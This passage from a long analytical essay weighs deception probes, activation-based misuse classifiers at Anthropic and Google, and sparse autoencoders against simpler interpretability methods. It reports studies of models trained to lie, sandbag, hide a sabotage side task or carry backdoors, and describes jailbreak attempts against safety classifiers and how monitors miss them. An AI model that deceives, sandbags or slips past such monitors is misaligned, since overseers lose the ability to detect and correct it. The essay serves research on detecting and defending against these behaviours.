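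Probes did badly on these models. A probe made with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but 0.52 on the trained ones. For a probe that read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the secret. Any such test has a version of this problem, because researchers can include only lies that they have some way to detect.

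### Larger models and more training data

Probes may have failed because the models were too weak to represent lying clearly, and there is some support for this. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and found that probes were better at detecting lies that a prompt had asked for when the model was more capable. A judge that could read the chain of thought outperformed the probes on nearly all the models. The exceptions were four older models that write no chain of thought, including Llama 3.3 70B, where the judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 and the probe between 0.74 and 0.84. Probes may therefore become more valuable if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

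The best results so far come from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, and the probes were still improving at the largest amount of data. Some of these probes are small networks that read many layers and tokens together. The researchers tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and told some of the agents to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for a scripted "No" with its score for a scripted "Yes".

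On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model.

This comparison favours the probes in some ways. The monitors had no access to the agent's chain of thought, which developers can read today. Monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than the best open ones because the companies' systems blocked many requests. The researchers also set each threshold using the test data. The agents were following instructions, so the results do not show that a probe would detect a model that decided on sabotage by itself.

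Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the secretive models from the UK institute and one of their own. One of these models can lie in the same words that another uses truthfully, so a monitor that sees only the answer cannot tell them apart. On five of the eight models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. That is much better than Cooney and colleagues had managed, although the new test included only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which did as well. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

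The probe did worst on a model trained to sandbag in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not realise that it sandbags until it sees itself do so, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they showed it an example. Another model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Perhaps the model behaves like a different character with each group and only one of them has the goal of promoting the company, in which case an auditor who talked to the other character would not find it.

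### Rare lies and false alarms

Even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in one reply out of 10,000, and a probe has the 95% recall and 1% false positive rate that once seemed realistic. In a million replies, the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

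If *p* is the share of replies that are deceptive, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With Cooney and colleagues' corrected recall of 73.2%, that share falls only to 0.73%. The false positive rate matters much more. For half the alarms to be real, the probe could flag no more than about one honest reply in 10,500, roughly a hundredth of the usual 1% rate.

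A second check can remove most of the false alarms. The probe flags about 10,000 of the million replies, few enough for a slower and more expensive monitor to check. If that monitor confirms 90% of the real lies and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 lies and 100 honest replies remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms are real. The company still misses the five lies that the probe didn't flag and about ten more that the monitor rejects.

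The calculation assumes that the monitor does not make the same mistakes as the probe. Natarajan and colleagues note that these probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. If the monitor had a similar weakness and confirmed 10% of the false alarms, only 8% of the alarms it confirmed would be real.

Deception is also harder to double-check than misuse. If a probe flags a request for help with a weapon, a second model can check the flag by reading the request, but a flagged "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true. On the *Liars' Bench* dataset of false denials, a language model acting as judge could not detect the lies, though it was the strongest detector on the benchmark overall. A useful second check would need other evidence, such as the model's answers when asked the same question several times in a setting where it has no reason to lie.

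False alarms are more likely on long tasks. If a probe checks each of an agent's 100 steps with a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent, an honest agent will set off at least one alarm 63% of the time. For this reason, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask a more specific question on their longer tasks, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

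### Use by developers

None of these papers reports that a developer runs a deception probe on live traffic. Hollinsworth and colleagues call developers' monitoring inadequate and strongly recommend probes for any risky model, which suggests the practice is not yet common. Some companies use probes to screen for harmful requests, which are easier to label than deception.

Deception probes pass the test of concrete use because they have a specific proposed job, which is to flag an agent's suspicious steps for review. When tested against known answers, they detect some kinds of lie but fail badly on others. They have beaten monitors that read only an agent's actions, but a judge that reads the chain of thought usually does better, and on secretive models, asking the model directly worked as well as probing it. There is little evidence from production models. Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic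 tried similar probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and Cooney and colleagues say the probes performed poorly. That was an experiment and not part of a release process, and no paper covered here describes a decision that a deception probe changed.

How much this matters depends on what a developer wants from a probe. Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that finding deceptive AI with even medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful", as one safeguard among several. Cooney and colleagues think that probes might meet such a standard, but that confident claims about what a model believes are well out of reach. A company would want that confidence before pausing a deployment based on a probe alone. Smith and colleagues point out that the company would first need evidence that the probe works on strategic deception, and nobody yet has the examples needed to produce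 that evidence.

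## Screening for misuse in deployed chatbots

A probe too unreliable to justify pausing a deployment may still be reliable enough to select conversations for closer review. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper on using probes this way. Anthropic's probe flags requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's flags requests for help with cyberattacks.

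Both companies train their models to refuse such requests. Users still find jailbreaks, so the companies also run classifiers that screen the conversation. Anthropic's first version, from 2025, consisted of two language models, one for the user's prompts and one for Claude's replies. According to Anthropic, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

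A probe can reduce the computation needed for screening because it reuses activations the chatbot has already computed. In a 2025 test, Anthropic found that a detector needing one extra layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the chatbot's computation. The result is preliminary because the attacks in that test had been aimed at other classifiers.

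### Anthropic's two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the system that followed. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of the activations from all of Claude's layers. Versions that used fewer layers caught fewer attacks.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. If a conversation begins with ordinary chemistry and ends with instructions for a weapon, the opening is labeled "harmful" too, and a probe trained in the usual way would learn to treat ordinary chemistry as a sign of harm.

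Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not condemn a whole exchange. They then gave each position *t* a weight in the training loss that depends on its averaged score *z*:

*weight at t* = exp(*z* at *t*) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −1 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. In a harmful exchange, almost all the training pressure falls on the third position, so the probe can still treat the first two as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the third score is a false alarm, and the same weighting penalises it heavily. The probe did worse when the researchers left out either change. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

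If the running average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second-stage classifier. Anthropic made this classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to recognise dangerous exchanges. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If it is too high, the system blocks the rest of the reply. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't normally lead to a refusal, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low.

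Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which usually means a system scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal.

### What the probe saves

Checking an exchange takes an average of *c* + *eC* in compute, where *c* is the compute used by the first stage, *e* is the share of exchanges it escalates, and *C* is the compute used by the second stage. Setting *C* to 1 is simplest, since compute is then measured in passes through the Haiku classifier.

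For the probe, *c* is almost zero. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Before adding the probe, Anthropic tried a small language model as the first stage. It used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic.

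| Design | First stage | Escalated share × second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku classifier on everything | 0 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Small language model first | 0.333 | 0.10 × 1 | 0.433 |
| Probe first | 0.00005 | 0.055 × 1 | 0.055 |

Replacing the small language model with a probe cuts the system's compute by a factor of about 8. This estimate, which assumes that escalated exchanges are no longer than average, agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to an older design that ran a more compute-intensive classifier on every exchange. The rest of the 40-fold reduction came from two-stage checking, a newer classifier and better engineering.

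When the first stage uses almost no computation, the total depends almost entirely on how many exchanges it escalates. A probe that escalated half of all exchanges would save only about half the computation needed to run the second stage on every exchange, so the probe's accuracy matters even when the second stage corrects its mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

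### Refusals and resistance to attack

Anthropic's announcement also presents the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 2025 rate of 0.38%. The probe accounts for little of this drop. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the version with one. Anthropic measured these rates at different times, so the small differences may mean nothing, but they are not evidence that the probe reduced refusals.

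Anthropic describes the refused queries as harmless, but Cunningham and colleagues count all refusals, whether or not the query was harmless. Most of the refused queries were probably harmless, because real attempts to get help with a weapon are likely to be much rarer than one query in 2,000. A chatbot company can tolerate these mistakes, since each one denies one user a single answer.

The evidence on attacks is more favourable to the probe, though less so than the headline result. Outsiders competing for bounties made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the two-stage system without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, so finding one is only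 weak evidence of improvement.

A replay of about 7,000 recorded attempts is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, then counted the attacks that still succeeded. About 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone, which almost matched the Haiku classifier. The two together did substantially better than either alone. They also did better than a pair of language-model classifiers, whose mistakes were more alike. But the attackers were not responding to the probe, and the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to test it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

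### Google's probes and very long prompts

Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded exchanges to 20,000 tokens for the replay. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several codebases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that standard probes failed on inputs of this length.

The probes use only activations from the user's input, taken from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for any classifier to identify, because someone who asks how to find a flaw in a program may want to exploit it or fix it.

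The simplest way to combine scores from many tokens is to average them. But if 200 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt belong to a malicious request and score 10, while the rest score −1, the average is −0.998, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens can set off a false alarm. One probe of that type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

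The researchers selected a compromise design. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation. The probe then computes a weighted average over every run of 10 tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as informative, and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts. An older design trained on long prompts did about as well but cost 22 times as much to train.

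| Error rate | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
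| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised by an AI model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Kramár and colleagues combine these rates, and one for harmless multi-turn conversations, into a single weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, since nearly all users are harmless. The selected probe's error is 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They nevertheless describe their probes as performing better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe did perform better under an earlier weighting, in which missed attacks counted a fifth as much. It scored 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The ranking depends on how much weight a company gives to missed attacks, and the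 margins of error are wide, but the difference in cost is the same under any weighting.

Google's two-stage design also differs from Anthropic's in that it sends only uncertain cases to a language model. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high, without a second opinion in either case. With Flash as the second stage, this made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues put the escalated share at about 8% in one place and about 3% in another. By the same calculation as before, checking a prompt would take about 1/12 or 1/33 of the compute of a pass through Flash. They also mention a setting that beats Flash with roughly a fiftieth of its compute, which would mean escalating about 2% of prompts.

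The probe did worst on disguised attacks, missing twice as many as Flash. Anthropic argues that internal probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Google's figures give that argument little support. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, but Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

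Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment" of misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and they thank the engineers who installed the probes. They describe live use more plainly than Anthropic does in its account of its shadow deployment. However, they don't report the refusal rate on live traffic or the share of traffic the probes cover. They also don't say what Gemini does with a flagged prompt, beyond applying a "misuse mitigation".

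### Claude Fable and Gemini 4

Both companies have released much stronger models since January, and it is less clear whether probes screen those. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Safety classifiers detect such queries, and a less capable model answers them instead. Anthropic describes the classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems", which could mean language models alone or language models combined with probes.

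Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back on the weaker model. This means fewer than 5% of sessions did, compared with the 0.05% of queries that the December system marked for refusal. The two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many queries. But much of the gap probably comes from the decision to block nearly all biology questions, which would produce many false alarms even if the detector identified those questions perfectly.

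Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, has sections on safeguards that operate while the model is answering and on how well the misuse safeguards resist attack. None of its section headings mentions probes, but headings are unlikely to include such detail, so they don't show whether Google still uses probes.

### Understanding models, or cheap access to them

Misuse probes have a better record than deception probes on the five tests. They have a specific job, they have caught known attacks, and Google has put them into a product, which is a downstream use. They roughly match language-model classifiers on accuracy and use far less compute, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the two work better together. Whether interpretability should get the credit remains in dispute. Anthropic thinks it should, calling its probes "a technique that builds on our interpretability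 research".

One argument against crediting mechanistic interpretability with these savings is that linear probes came before most of the work now called by that name. Kramár and colleagues trace them to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. Probes also explain very little, since an engineer can train one on labelled exchanges, install it and save a great deal of money without learning why any exchange was flagged. The cost calculation above depends on Claude having already computed the activations and on Anthropic, which owns the model, being able to read them, but not on anyone understanding Claude.

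How the two teams improved their probes supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training loss and used more layers. Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines scores. They also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the best did about as well as the researchers' own choice. If understanding Gemini's internals had been essential, a search guided only by error rates should have done worse.

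AlphaEvolve, however, started from an attention probe, a design that Kramár and colleagues credit to earlier research on probes and sparse autoencoders. Such research also gave engineers reason to expect that a weighted sum of activations could detect something as abstract as a dangerous request. Nanda also co-wrote the paper, and a company without an interpretability team like his might never have thought of using activations, even with the same access to them.

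Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the probe picks up something like Claude's "gut intuitions" that a request is harmful. Its best evidence is that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes, although they were trained on much the same examples. But that could be because the probe reads the activations of a larger model than Haiku, and different models often misjudge different texts. The extra false alarms on harmless science questions also suggest that the probe responds partly to the topic. To test Anthropic's claim, researchers would have to identify the features the probe relies on and check whether changing them changes its output. Neither company needed to do this to save money with a probe.

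Misuse probes are a real payoff of interpretability if the term covers any method that reads a model's internals, and interpretability researchers probably made them available sooner. In the narrower sense of explaining how a model works, interpretability deserves less credit, since the probes are useful mainly because reading the internals takes little compute. The narrower sense is the relevant one for the more ambitious promises on Nanda's list, such as auditing a model for a hidden goal, where a second model may not be able to check a probe's result by reading the chat.

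## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

To train a misuse probe, a company has to know what it is looking for and collect labelled examples. An auditor who suspects only that a model has some hidden problem has nothing to label. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help such an auditor, because an SAE learns features without labels. By early 2025, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, SAEs had been the hot topic of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half, but few researchers had rigorously compared them with standard alternatives.

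### How an SAE splits an activation

Anthropic found that it could not identify Claude's concepts by looking at individual neurons, the units that each produce a single number, because each concept was spread over many neurons and each neuron was involved in many concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. An SAE is meant to recover those directions. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, which describes a signal using as few items from a dictionary as possible.

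An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma models:

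*z* = JumpReLU(*x* · *W*ₑ + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *z* · *W*ₔ + *b*ₔ

*loss* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀

Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* of both parts, and the threshold below which JumpReLU sets a feature's strength to zero. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to the number of active features multiplied by a constant *λ* that the engineer chooses.

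Suppose activations had only three numbers and the dictionary had four features: "alcohols" with direction (1, 0, 0), "temperatures" with (0, 1, 0), "formal writing" with (0, 0, 1) and "giving a false answer" with (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the activation for the wrong ethanol answer is (2, 1.9, 2.4), there are at least two good ways to describe it:

| Description | Squared error | Active features | Loss if *λ* = 0.1 | Loss if *λ* = 0.001 |
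|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × alcohols + 3.06 × false answer | 0.0064 | 2 | 0.2064 | 0.0084 |
| 2 × alcohols + 1.9 × temperatures + 2.4 × formal writing | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

With the larger penalty, the first description has the lower loss, and an auditor would see the false answer. With the smaller penalty, the second has the lower loss, and the auditor would see nothing suspicious, though the activation is the same. The first description also leaves out a small remainder, (0, 0.064, −0.048), which may contain something the auditor needs.

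Real dictionaries are far larger. The SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features, and on average only 10 or 11 are active at a time. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature based on the passages that activate it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a dictionary can go wrong. For example, some features may never activate, some may duplicate others, and an SAE may learn different features when training starts from different random numbers.

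The method also assumes that a model's concepts add up as they do in the table. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports exceptions. Hewitt trained one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two directions that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated task. He deliberately looked for such directions, so they may be rare among those an SAE learns.

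### The hopes of 2024

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic gave safety as a motive in its announcement, arguing that it is hard to trust a model not to give harmful, biased or untruthful answers if nobody knows how it works. Anthropic's undated handout, *Interpretability info sheet*, is a little more specific, describing hypothetical tools that would warn when a model is being deceptive or considering a dangerous output.

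A warning of that kind requires the dictionary to contain a feature for deception, and that feature must be active when the model deceives and inactive when it doesn't. Finding a feature that looks right doesn't establish how many deceptions it misses or how many false alarms it raises.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, and in March 2025 it published a test of whether they were worth the effort, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, they should already enable something that was hard to do without them.

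They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some wrapped in one of four jailbreaks. Others contained a harmful request in a harmless setting, for example by asking only how many words it had. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless settings, one of which was a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text. A detector that had only learned the quirks of the training set should fail on these prompts.

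The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up many accidental patterns. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer.

Instead, the ordinary probe generalized better. Its AUROC was 1.0 on prompts like those in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. Probes using around 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe when the prompts changed. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

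Part of the trouble was that an SAE loses some of the information in the original activations. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of concepts.

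This result covers one concept in one model, and the probe's score of 0.999 left almost no room for another method to beat it. Deception would be a more revealing test, since ordinary probes often fail on unfamiliar lies. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research tried SAE-based probes on deception and that ordinary probes did better. They also cite one contrary result, from Anthropic, in which SAE features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. That advantage came from taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and Smith and colleagues suspect that an ordinary probe with a better way of combining tokens would match it.

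The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among several. It said its own results would not have justified this without similar findings from other groups, and it guessed that the field as a whole was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. The decision came before the wider change of direction that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described that December.

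### AxBench

One of those other groups, at Stanford, compared how well about a dozen methods detected and steered 500 concepts in two Gemma models (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *AxBench*). They took the concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's features, so an SAE had supposedly learned every concept. For the methods that needed labelled data, a language model wrote 144 examples per concept.

The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on one pulls the overall score down sharply, and a 0 on any of them makes it 0. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge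 gets 0, as does one that repeats "bridge" until it makes no sense.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
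| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting, which here means asking the model in words to include the concept, beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, which did best among the methods that steer with a single direction, so they had a stake in its success, but they had no such stake in prompting.

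Bad labels seem to explain much of the SAEs' low detection score. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to find the feature that best matched each concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That still only matches a classifier that uses word counts and none of the model's internals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that SAEs might do better with good labels.

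Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in May 2026. They matched Gemma Scope features to Stack Exchange post tags, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but overall they were still less effective than prompting.

The rebuttal is right that some SAE features steer well. But the 50 best matches from each forum are weak evidence of how well a typical feature in a dictionary of 131,000 steers, and finding them took labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen also took LoRA's score from AxBench without running LoRA on their new concepts. Prompting scored higher on those concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "*controlled*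 damage" to a model and consider it less useful in products than in research.

They suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train chatbots to obey prompts. That doesn't matter to a company that wants a change in behaviour, unless a prompt would defeat the purpose. If the company wants a model to forget that it is being tested, for example, an instruction to ignore the test would reveal it.

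### Why so few papers made the comparison

Most SAE papers evaluated SAEs on their own training objective, reporting the reconstruction error or how much worse the model predicted text when researchers replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. These scores are useful for choosing between two SAEs, but researchers can't use them to compare an SAE with a prompt, because a prompt has no reconstruction error. Better scores therefore don't show whether a safety team should use an SAE at all.

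Researchers relied on such scores because nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so they had nothing to check a dictionary against. Many papers therefore added an automatic test of how well a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) shows that a high score can mean little. In many settings, SAEs trained on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored similarly to SAEs from trained models, both for their labels and for reconstruction.

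Comparing the methods on a separate task, such as detecting harmful prompts, avoids this problem. A dictionary of meaningless features might reconstruct activations well, but it should not catch more harmful prompts than a good probe.

### Detection and discovery

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these were the wrong tasks. Both Google DeepMind and the Stanford group chose a concept in advance and tested which method handled it best, and a method trained on examples of that concept should win. But if a developer has never thought of sandbagging, nobody will collect examples of it or train a probe for it. Someone looking through the SAE features active during a chemistry test might still find an unexpected one for false answers. Wu and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that their supervised methods work only when the concept is known beforehand.

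Google DeepMind's own project provides some evidence for this. When the team looked at which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the top features seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main experiment. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read the prompts. Fixing the data also helped the ordinary probes, so the final comparison somewhat understates the SAEs' contribution.

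Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test of discovery in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They too found SAE features helpful at first for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. In one collection of sentences labelled for grammar, so many labels were wrong that a single feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as well as the labels did. But they then got similar results with simpler methods. One was to run an ordinary probe over a large body of general text and read the highest-scoring passages. Passages full of question marks, for example, would show that the probe had learned punctuation.

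Kantamneni and colleagues also tested detection in conditions that should favour SAEs. SAE probes did best on some individual datasets, mainly where many labels were wrong or, possibly, where there was little data. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

These results weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for interpretability, since reading a probe's top-scoring passages also uses a model's internals. They also concern faults in datasets, while an auditor is looking for faults in a model. Someone can usually confirm a suspected fault in a dataset by reading a few examples, but a feature labelled "giving a false answer" needs much more checking. Smith and colleagues remain hopeful about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, and some of the teams that searched a model for a planted goal used SAEs.

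### Back to neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether an SAE's dictionary is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described using as few active neurons as SAE features. In November, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, published two pieces defending the use of neurons. In one of them, the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition.

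*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a few strongly active neurons. AI agents wrote a description of what each neuron does, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

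An old objection to interpreting single neurons is that they are active on unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, argue that such a neuron may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

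Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons can be used without extra training. A neuron's activation can serve as a detector, and the fixed direction that the neuron adds to the model's activations can be used for steering. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions, and the words that its output promoted.

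On open models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and Google DeepMind likewise found that SAEs did worse than probes. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. The detection result helps someone who has a concept in mind but no examples. But that person could also ask a language model whether a text is harmful, and in AxBench, asking a model worked nearly as well as the best probes.

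The auditing results bear more directly on discovery. Shone and Dunlap took fine-tuned models that researchers had given backdoors or other hidden misbehaviour, and compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The differences helped an auditor find what had changed. An auditor could attempt something similar with an SAE, but would first have to train one or find one that fits the model.

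Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which a developer trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, by a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. A company that planned to release a model's weights because the model had unlearned such material would have reason to reconsider.

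### How SAEs do on the five tests

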